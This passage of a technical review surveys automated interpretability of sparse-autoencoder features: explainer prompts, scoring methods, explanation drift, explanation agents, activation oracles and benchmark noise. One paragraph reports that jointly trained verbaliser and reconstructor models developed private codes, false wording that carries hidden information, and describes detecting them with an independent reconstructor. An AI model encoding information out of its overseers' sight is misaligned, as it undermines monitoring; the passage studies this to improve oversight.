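For the first two, 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. If *p* is the chance that the feature fires more strongly on a text with the concept than on one without it, the score is |2*p* − 1|, so 0.6 corresponds to a chance of 80%. The table shows what several changes did for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,384 features. Each row gives the average before and after the change:

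| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| brackets around active tokens → list of strengths | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| 5 snippets → 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| no worked examples → 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Neuronpedia's descriptions → the paper's own | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.69 |

Faithfulness stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 throughout. Listing strengths has little effect, and earlier work by the research lab Transluce had favoured brackets. Paulo and colleagues use both in their prompt, and their median detection score fell by only 0.01 when they removed the strengths. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't improve their results.

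The largest gain came from replacing the whole pipeline, although Puri and colleagues call the differences from the standard method minor. They changed the prompt and cleaned the text, for example by splitting it into sentences and removing duplicates. But they used FADE to help refine their prompt, so part of the gain may come from fitting the prompt to that measure.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

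All the prompts above show the explainer where a feature fires. A description can also be based on what the feature makes the model write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and financial competition and pushes the model towards words about war. Either description alone is incomplete, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

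Gur-Arieh and colleagues obtain the second half in two ways. The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs a single matrix multiplication:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here *v<sub>f</sub>* is the feature's vector (for an SAE, its decoder vector), and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step. *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that turns an internal state into one score per token in the vocabulary. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts, sets the feature to a high value and records which tokens' scores change most.

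They then tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more strongly on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature and two random others, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets of generated text fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

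On neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of descriptions based on activating examples passed the input test, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. On residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, example-based descriptions did worst on the output test, at 49% compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Descriptions usually did best on both tests when the explainer had both kinds of evidence. Puri and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they used a feature's ten most promoted words as its description. These word lists scored higher than example-based descriptions on faithfulness (0.29 compared with 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57).

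Two explanations of one feature can differ and both be correct if one describes what activates the feature and the other describes its effect on the model's output. An explanation may appear to change only because someone added the tokens the feature promotes to the explainer's prompt.

### Replacing the explainer

Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that later work on automated explanation followed. They gave GPT-4 text that activated a GPT-2 neuron and asked it for a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations, and they scored the description by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. According to Puri and colleagues, Bills and colleagues used the five examples that activated each neuron most strongly.

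No single model has taken GPT-4's place. GPT-4o mini wrote many of the descriptions in public libraries, and Transluce trained its own explainer from Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses open models from Qwen and Mistral, and some later systems run on GPT-5 or Claude. Puri and colleagues compared six explainers on the Gemma 2 2B dictionary:

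| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The smallest model often failed to follow the required answer format. Its faithfulness score was only 0.10, while the other five models scored between 0.15 and 0.19. The gains are modest above 3 billion parameters. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o raised clarity by only 0.03, while replacing Neuronpedia's descriptions raised it by 0.14. GPT-4o mini was also the evaluator, which may have given the two OpenAI explainers an advantage.

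Paulo and colleagues found a similar plateau. The median detection score was 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.74 for human explainers and 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B. They had not tuned the prompt for Claude, which might have done better with a tuned one. All of these models date from 2024, so the plateau may reflect the limits of that generation, or of these tests, more than a limit on how good an explanation can get.

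### A test for explanation drift

Explainers with equal average scores can still describe the same feature differently. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *SAGE* that different language models often give divergent explanations of one feature, which they consider a basic problem of the field. Explanation drift is a change in the explanation without a change in the feature.

Comparing the wording is a poor way to detect it. Two texts can share no words and make the same predictions, or look alike and make different ones, and van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stayed similar even when their scores varied substantially. One of Han and colleagues' cases shows how this can happen. The unit in question belongs to a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, for the model Qwen3-4B. The standard method described it as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". Han and colleagues'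 method called it a detector of the ending of "can't". Both descriptions concern English contractions, but they disagree about most of them:

| Input | "n't" contractions | "can't" only | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| can't | fires | fires | fires |
| won't | fires | silent | silent |
| don't | fires | silent | silent |

A general test for drift can work the same way:

1. Keep the feature, the snippets, their order and the prompt fixed. Run the old explainer and the new one several times each.
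2. Collect new inputs. These should include text from the whole range of firing strengths, text where the feature is silent, and text written so that the explanations disagree.
3. Have one fixed scorer predict from each explanation separately whether the feature fires on each input.
4. Count how often the predictions from the two explainers disagree, and subtract how often predictions from repeated runs of the same explainer disagree.
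5. Run the subject model on the inputs to see which predictions were right.

The repeated runs matter because an explainer that samples its words can contradict itself, and without them this would count as an effect of the new model. The last step separates drift from improvement. Suppose there are *n* inputs, and the new explanation alone is right on *b* of them and the old one alone on *c*. Since each prediction is yes or no, exactly one explanation is right whenever they disagree:

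$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

With 100 inputs and *b* = *c* = 10, 20% of the predictions change but accuracy stays the same, so comparing scores alone would miss the change. With *b* = 18 and *c* = 2, 20% of the predictions again change, but accuracy rises by 16 points, so the new explanation describes the same feature better. The "can't" case is an improvement of this kind on the inputs in the table.

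A handful of disagreements isn't enough to show which explanation is better. If both were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. Ten disagreements would then split eight to two or more unevenly 11% of the time, and nine to one or more unevenly 2% of the time.

The inputs should also be hard. If most of them are unrelated to the feature, both explanations will correctly predict that it is inactive, and the disagreement will look small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes examples on which the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder vector fires, and these would suit a drift test well. However, its two language models each test only the other's descriptions, so the explainer and the scorer change together, and a difference in scores between the two arrangements could come from either.

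### Labels in public libraries

Many researchers never run an explainer and instead rely on labels from a public library such as Neuronpedia. Some evidence suggests that these labels are repeatable as long as the explainer stays the same. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,080 features with public labels from Neuronpedia and Transluce, generated new labels with GPT-4o mini, and found that they matched the public ones.

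A repeatable label can still be poor. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". Texts written from that label would mostly be about clothing and would not activate the feature. They also found that Neuronpedia's labels had an average clarity of 0.29 for a larger dictionary of about 65,000 features, against 0.43 for the smaller one. Their own labels raised clarity to 0.46 for the larger dictionary and 0.57 for the smaller, so relabelling helped both but did not remove the gap. They suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts so finely that the explainer has difficulty describing the differences.

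No long-run study of explanation drift exists. Such a study would keep the features, examples and prompt fixed and compare what successive generations of explainers predict about new text. Neuronpedia keeps labels from several explainers side by side, but the three labels of feature 5923 come from two prompt formats as well as three models, so comparing such labels could not isolate the effect of the explainer. A study that starts now would also have to save the old explanations, since companies retire hosted models.

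### Agents that test their explanations

An ordinary explainer model reads its examples once and writes a description. Several recent systems instead let language models test a description on new text and revise it. In Han and colleagues' SAGE, GPT-5 starts from the ten snippets that activate a feature most strongly and writes four candidate explanations. For each one, GPT-5 writes text that should activate the feature, and SAGE runs the subject model on it. GPT-5 then looks at the result and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries a different text.

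In one case, the baseline described a Gemma 2 2B feature as representing synchronisation between threads (parallel strands of a running program), especially locks. SAGE confirmed that the feature fired on locking code in several programming languages, then tested a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. That sentence didn't raise the feature's activation, so the final description excludes ordinary locks. Snippets in which the feature fires can't reveal this boundary, because they include no examples that fail to activate it.

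Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both, on 120 features from three models. They measured how often text written from the explanation activates the feature, and how well the explanation predicts activation on existing text. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer, SAGE's advantage was 0.28 on the first measure and 0.07 on the second. The first measure resembles what SAGE's agent does while producing an explanation, so the 0.07 gain is the fairer estimate of how much the explanations improved.

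*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each explanation on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. It ranks the original explanation and up to four revisions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

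These figures don't show that revising helps. If the original and four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would still rank first 80% of the time by chance. It would be fairer to choose one revision in advance and compare it with the original on fresh prompts.

Their individual cases are better evidence. One feature responded to informal French, although its label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and every revised explanation mentioned informal French. For another feature, the explanations "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" scored almost equally well, so the agent reported several meanings. An explainer that must give one answer could choose either, and switching between them would look like drift even though both were partly right.

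Agents make explanation harder to repeat exactly, because the model chooses its own tests and an early result affects all the later ones. The system in *From Input to Output* (2026) also turns successful revisions into reusable skills that guide its work on later features, so a feature's explanation could depend on which features the agent had studied before. But agents can leave a record of their tests. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system logs every prompt and measurement, so anyone with the model and the dictionary can check the evidence for a description without running the agent again.

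### Models trained to describe activations

A trained explainer can work without examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder vector into a language model's internal state and fine-tunes the later layers to describe it in words. The fine-tuned model also works on unseen features and on separately trained dictionaries. Because it uses no text snippets, there is no sampling rule or random draw that could change the explanation. But features with the same decoder vector can fire on different text, and this method can't distinguish them.

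Other trained explainers describe the activation at a particular place in a text instead of a dictionary feature. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Its answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the subject model had to recommend walking or driving, and the oracle received activations from text in which the model had already given its answer. The activations were the same each time:

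| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

A researcher who had asked only the first question might have concluded that the activations did not contain the answer. The third question offers two options, so guessing would give about eight correct answers. The researcher would get no warning from the oracle's reply, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it is plain text with no sign of certainty.

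A correct answer is also ambiguous. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader could.

Natural language autoencoders replace the questions with a reconstruction task. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. The two models train together, starting with text written by another language model because, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable without this step. In Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that text, so using a different Claude version could also change the descriptions.

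Explanations also depend on how long the verbaliser is trained and for what goal. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became better at revealing a book's historical period, or a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, early in training and then got worse, even while reconstruction kept improving. They also tried penalising false claims throughout training, which reduced them, but apparently by making the descriptions vaguer. Given an activation from a text about Cornell gift cards and a Korean language programme, the standard verbaliser named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the penalised one wrote "likely university setting".

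Retraining such a model with a new seed takes little compute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B in ten hours on one high-end GPU. The few studies that have tried several seeds suggest that average scores are fairly stable but particular abilities are much less stable. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), an extra training stage raised the score for capturing the gist of a text by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The gain for Wikipedia text was smaller and, relative to its size, varied more with the seed.

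Bazzani and Mossing trained three seeds of each main version. One of their tests checks whether a description reveals that the subject model has made up a fact, which a safety auditor would want to know. The results varied so much between seeds that they did not use this test to compare versions.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used texts built from templates with known facts, so individual claims could be checked. A simple classifier could read one of these facts from the activation every time, but the verbaliser stated it correctly in 44% to 96% of cases, depending on the seed. Dingeto also retrained the pair of models five times in the standard way, and each time the pair developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. An independently trained reconstructor made these codes detectable. Changing the coded wording affected it in only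 8% to 23% of cases, compared with 53% to 89% for the original reconstructor, while true claims kept their effect.

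## How much of an explanation's score comes from the scoring procedure

Researchers use scores to choose between explanations, pick out features worth studying and compare dictionaries. But a score depends on the type of test, the test texts and the scorer as well as on the explanation. If the same explanation gets very different scores when these other factors change, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

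### Four ways to score an explanation

The simulation score, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, is the correlation between predicted and real firing strengths. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* writes it as

$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where *a<sub>st</sub>* is the real strength on token *t* of text *s*, *â<sub>st</sub>* is the prediction, and a bar marks an average over all tokens. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so it tests whether the scorer gets the pattern right, not the scale.

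In detection, the scorer judges whole texts. With yes-or-no answers, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing texts accepted}}{\text{all firing texts}}+\frac{\text{silent texts rejected}}{\text{all silent texts}}\right)$$

With ten texts of each kind, each correct answer adds 0.05 to the score, so 0.65 means 13 correct answers out of 20. Fuzzing, in which the scorer judges marked tokens, uses the same formula.

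For purity, which comes from FADE, the scorer labels which texts contain the concept. Researchers drop the unclear ones, sort the rest by how strongly the feature fires and calculate the average precision:

$$AP=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{j}{\text{rank of the } j\text{th concept text}}$$

Here *m* is the number of texts that contain the concept. If three texts contain it and they rank first, second and fifth, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. Ranking the texts at random gives a purity roughly equal to the share of texts that contain the concept. Purity therefore has no fixed chance level like the 0.5 of detection and fuzzing, and values from different sets of texts may not be comparable.

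The choice of score matters because the scores only partly agree. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the combined detection and fuzzing score has a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the two share about 37% of their variance (0.61²). Detection and fuzzing are popular because they are faster. Scoring five examples takes about 4 seconds, compared with 74 for simulation.

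### Measuring whether a score repeats

Van der Ben and colleagues measure repeatability with two statistics. One is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance due to real differences between features, which researchers can estimate by scoring every feature *c* times:

$$ICC=\frac{MS_b-MS_w}{MS_b+(c-1)\,MS_w}$$

*MS<sub>w</sub>* is the variance of a single feature's *c* scores, averaged over features. *MS<sub>b</sub>* is *c* times the variance of the features' mean scores. If the features differed only by noise, the two quantities would be about equal and the ICC would be near 0. The estimated ICC can be negative, although a true share of variance can't be.

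The other statistic is for researchers who want only the best features. It compares the top *k* features from two rounds of scoring, *A* and *B*, by dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either list (the Jaccard index). It then divides the result by what chance would give with *N* features:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{lift}=\frac{J}{k/(2N-k)}$$

With 250 features and *k* = 10, each feature in one random list has a 10/250 chance of being in the other. Two random lists therefore share 0.4 features on average and have a Jaccard index of about 0.4/19.6 = 0.02. Real lists share whole numbers of features:

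| Shared features out of ten | Jaccard index | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 21 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 | 49 |

Van der Ben and colleagues count a lift of at least 2 as a pass. This threshold is very low, because two top-ten lists pass even if they share only one feature.

### Changing the examples, corpus, explainer and wording

Van der Ben and colleagues studied one dictionary for each of two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They scored about 250 features in most experiments and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

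- **Corpus.** They took texts from the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw.** They took five random samples of ten texts from the 100 on which a feature fired most strongly, and explained and scored the feature afresh each time.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini explained the features from the same ten texts.
- **Paraphrase.** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times, and the original and all three versions went through the same test texts.

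Gemini Flash was the scorer. The table gives the ICC for each change (below 0.5 is poor, 0.75 or more is good):

| Change | Subject model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
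| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, scores were fairly stable when the wording changed, less stable when the explainer changed, and unstable when the texts changed. When new texts were drawn, simulation and purity scores contained almost no repeatable information about individual features.

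Feature 13746 in the Pythia dictionary shows how large the changes can be. All five explanations concern formal or technical writing, but the simulation score ranges from −0.316 to 0.707:

| Draw | Explanation | Simulation | Detection | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" | −0.316 | 0.600 | 0.778 |
| 2 | "Formal or technical documents, including scientific paper abstracts, legal" | 0.401 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
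| 3 | "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums" | 0.707 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 4 | "Formal or technical documents, such as academic papers" | 0.451 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 5 | "Technical discussions, problem-solving, or academic content" | −0.155 | 0.650 | 0.276 |

These explanations differ slightly, but feature 2208 rules out wording as the main cause of the varying scores. Three of the feature's five draws have the same printed explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, and their simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The detection score was 0.650 each time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test texts. The paraphrase results support this, because simulation scores were highly repeatable when the test texts stayed the same.

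Small tests are noisy. The correlation between two unrelated lists of ten numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.33. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their score as a token-by-token comparison, but the simulation prompt they print specifies one number per text. If the score compares whole texts, it uses far fewer numbers than the original method and should be noisier.

### A shift that all features share

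Noise from small tests should largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of features, but the average simulation and purity scores also changed from draw to draw:

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
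| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two models have different dictionaries and features, yet their averages rise and fall together. Independent random samples for each feature wouldn't do this, so something in each draw must have affected nearly all features in the same way. The random seed may have picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 texts, for example the 3rd, 17th and 40th. If so, giving each feature its own seed would remove the shared shift.

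The shift also explains how some ICCs could be clearly below zero, because it adds to the variance within each feature but not to the differences between features. However, it can't be the whole reason for the poor ICCs. The published averages and standard deviations imply that, without the shift, the ICC for simulation and purity would still be only about 0.1 on Pythia and below 0.05 on Apertus. A shift that is the same for all features also can't change their ranking, yet the top-ten lists for simulation had a lift of just 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, and two draws usually had no top-ten feature in common.

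### Reading the other results

A scoring method can have a good ICC and still produce an unstable top ten. When the explainer changed on Pythia, detection had an ICC of 0.75 but a lift of only 2.6 (the two top-ten lists shared one feature). Purity had a worse ICC (0.48) but a much better lift (21, or six shared features). Ties may explain detection's low lift. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features have the same score, and a single answer can decide which of them make the list.

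With new draws, fuzzing had the highest ICC on both models, although Van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable under every change and call detection the most stable score. The average fuzzing score was only 0.51 to 0.57 in all their experiments, barely above guessing. When a scorer can hardly do the task, noise will hide any differences between features. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, good explanations reached fuzzing scores of 0.8 to 0.95, so the poor ICCs may reflect Van der Ben and colleagues' version of the test more than fuzzing in general.

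Low ICCs between corpora partly reflect real differences, because what a feature responds to can depend on the text. One Pythia feature responded to bacteria and infections in the Pile and to computer viruses in GitHub code, and both explanations had good simulation scores (0.87 and 0.79). But ICCs were also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both broad text collections, so such differences are a less convincing reason for the low ICCs there.

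### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Many papers use explanation scores to argue that one type of SAE is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the effects of the pipeline and the architecture on these scores, using a BatchTopK, a Matryoshka and a standard L1 dictionary for each model. They attribute 50% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia to the draw, 38% to the corpus and 2% to the architecture. Architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection scores on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. Together, pipeline choices accounted for more of the variance than architecture did for all four scores on both models.

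These percentages are approximate. The experiments only partly overlap, and the paper's text gives somewhat different figures from its table (59% for the draw and almost 7% for architecture in the Pythia example). The shares for the pipeline and architecture add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features, so the percentages are best read as a comparison of these five sources with each other.

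In one experiment on Apertus, the BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.70 for detection and the Matryoshka dictionary averaged 0.62. In another experiment, which compared explainers, the same BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.62 with the same explainer and corpus. BatchTopK's apparent advantage of 0.08 was therefore as large as the difference between its own scores in the two experiments.

The study covers one layer per model, two explainers of similar size and one scorer. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it may have handled its own rewordings unusually well. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia stayed high for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87) but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

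*C$^{2}$R* (2026) rescored its explanations with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, and the two sets of scores correlated at more than 0.81 for every SAE method. Both scorers are OpenAI models from the same generation, so scorers from different companies might agree less. Three human annotators also repeated the explaining and scoring for 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. Their individual predictions agreed with GPT-5 mini's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74.

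### Reseeding a benchmark

SAEBench, the most widely used benchmark suite for SAEs, reports averages over many features or tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measures how much these averages vary by chance by running SAEBench's tests five times on one fixed dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. SAEBench's explanation score comes from a detection-type test and is averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen features.

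| Test | What it measures | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | classifying texts from five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | predicting from explanations which texts activate features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | classifying texts from one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
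| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | removing a misleading cue from a classifier by deleting ten features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | damaging one classifier but not related ones by deleting 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who tests two dictionaries once each. Both scores contain noise with standard deviation *s*, so the noise in their difference has standard deviation *s*√2. If *s* were known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × *s* = 2.77*s* to be significant at the 5% level. Since five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value of the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom:

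$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78\times\sqrt2\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

For the explanation score, *s* is 0.004, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016. Testing each dictionary several times lowers the threshold. Chanin puts it at about 1.0*s* for five runs per dictionary, but the formula in the paper gives about 1.5*s*, or 0.006.

By this standard, the average explanation score is quite repeatable. It was also similar across teams for a smaller Gemma dictionary, where Chanin's runs averaged 0.820 and SAEBench's published score is 0.828. The true noise could be larger than the estimate in the table, because an estimate from five runs can easily be off by a factor of two.

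### When the dictionary is retrained as well

Even when scores are reliable, comparing two dictionary designs takes more than one training seed, because each seed produces a somewhat different dictionary. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each, and compared them on 34 metrics. On nine of those metrics, including SCR with ten features and sparse probing with one, a different version scored best with each seed.

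In these nine cases, the metrics gave no clear sign of which version was best. The cases don't show more contradiction than expected, because if the winner for each seed were random, all three winners would differ for about 13 of the 34 metrics (38%). The versions did differ in some ways, since reconstruction error ranked all four in the same order with every seed.

Across the three seeds, two different versions had the highest explanation score. The choice of version accounted for 16% of the score's variance, the training seed for 11%, and changes between checkpoints of the same run for 72%. Chanin considers 16% weak evidence of a real difference between versions.

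SCR and TPP have more serious problems. With 500 deleted features, both scores got worse during training, as if an untrained dictionary were better. Chanin also tested them on artificial data with known true features, where SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones, even with the standard setting of ten deleted features. Chanin advises against using either test to compare SAEs.

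### Averages repeat better than single scores

Chanin found a reliable explanation score and van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable ones, but the results are compatible because an average over many features can be stable even if the individual scores are not. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 features five times, their average had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the errors are independent across features, the noise in a single feature's score is √1,000 times larger, or about 0.06. Two features' scores would then have to differ by about 0.18 to show with confidence which has the better explanation, while a difference of 0.016 is enough for two dictionaries.

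Van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores were also stable on average but not for individual features. The average stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 in all ten combinations of model and draw, while the ICC for individual features was 0.18 and 0.07. But averaging can't remove an error that all features share. Their average simulation score on Pythia changed by 0.65 between two draws, and scoring more features would not have reduced that difference.

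Rankings of individual features aren't always this fragile. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, one scorer, a commercial decision model called Jev, simulated 49 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia's short snippets and on ordinary windows of text. Scores were higher on the snippets for 44 features, apparently because of the snippets' length, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, so much of the order stayed the same.

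The two studies threaten different uses of explanation scores. Van der Ben and colleagues' results are a problem for anyone who picks individual features by score, whether to steer a model, build a circuit or show the best examples in a paper. Repeating the test can help. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *c* independent draws:

$$ICC_c=\frac{c\cdot ICC}{1+(c-1)\,ICC}$$

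For detection on Pythia, a single draw has an ICC of 0.18. Averaging five draws would raise it to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. If the ICC of a single draw is zero, averaging more draws will not raise it, and the test itself has to change.

Chanin's results mainly cast doubt on claims that a small change in training produced a better SAE. A gap of 0.01 in the average explanation score is within the noise of a single test, and even a larger gap may not reappear with new training seeds. Comparisons of scores from different papers are even less reliable, because the corpus, the sampling rule and the prompts usually differ too.

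Repeated scoring also can't reduce the risk of choosing a feature for steering that has the wrong decoder vector. Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of a Gemma dictionary, so each feature fired on the same text as before but added the wrong vector to the activations. The explanation score stayed at 0.790 because it depends only on when features fire. A random encoder with the same number of active features still scored 0.694, so most of the 0.790 doesn't require learned features.

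### When the scorer can do without the explanation

A scorer might also get good results without using the explanation. The clearest evidence comes from a related field, research on explaining the decisions of text classifiers. ConSim, a method from 2025, scores these explanations by having a language model, the simulator, read them and measuring how well it then predicts the classifier's answers. An explanation can be a list of concepts, such as "teeth" and "dentistry" for the class "dentist". In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed ConSim with different classifiers and a different simulator.

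The broad ranking of explanation methods stayed the same, but their scores depended on the prompt format. Concepts from an SAE again did better than no explanation, and concepts from two older statistical methods again came near the bottom. The original format listed all the texts, then the concepts, then the classifier's answers, and asked for 20 predictions at once. The new format kept each text together with its answer, replaced symbols such as "++" with words, and asked for one prediction at a time. With the new format, scores rose significantly for eight of ten types of prompt and fell for one. Across matched settings, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.87. Comparing two methods within one format is therefore fairly safe, but comparing one method's score in the old format with another's in the new one could give the wrong winner.

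Poché and colleagues then gave the simulator only the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's answers. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They had chosen the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct class would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, the simulator had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

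Adding explanations raised scores only slightly, and their content sometimes made no difference. In one task, the classifier sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. For "dentist", an SAE supplied a concept with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", which count in favour of the class, while another method supplied "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which counts against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on this task. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulator to copy the classifier, even when the simulator disagreed, generally lowered scores.

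The explanations may have contained little information that the simulator lacked, so these results don't prove that it ignored them. Poché and colleagues used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models might make better use of the explanations. The method also differs from scoring an SAE feature, because a simulator can often identify a dentist's biography without an explanation but has no comparable way to predict when feature 13746 fires.

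ConSim hides the class names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations what each label means. Poché and colleagues tested this setup with an explanation that gives only the real name of each hidden class. It outscored all the real explanation methods, although it contains no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions.

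## Controls for results produced by the method itself

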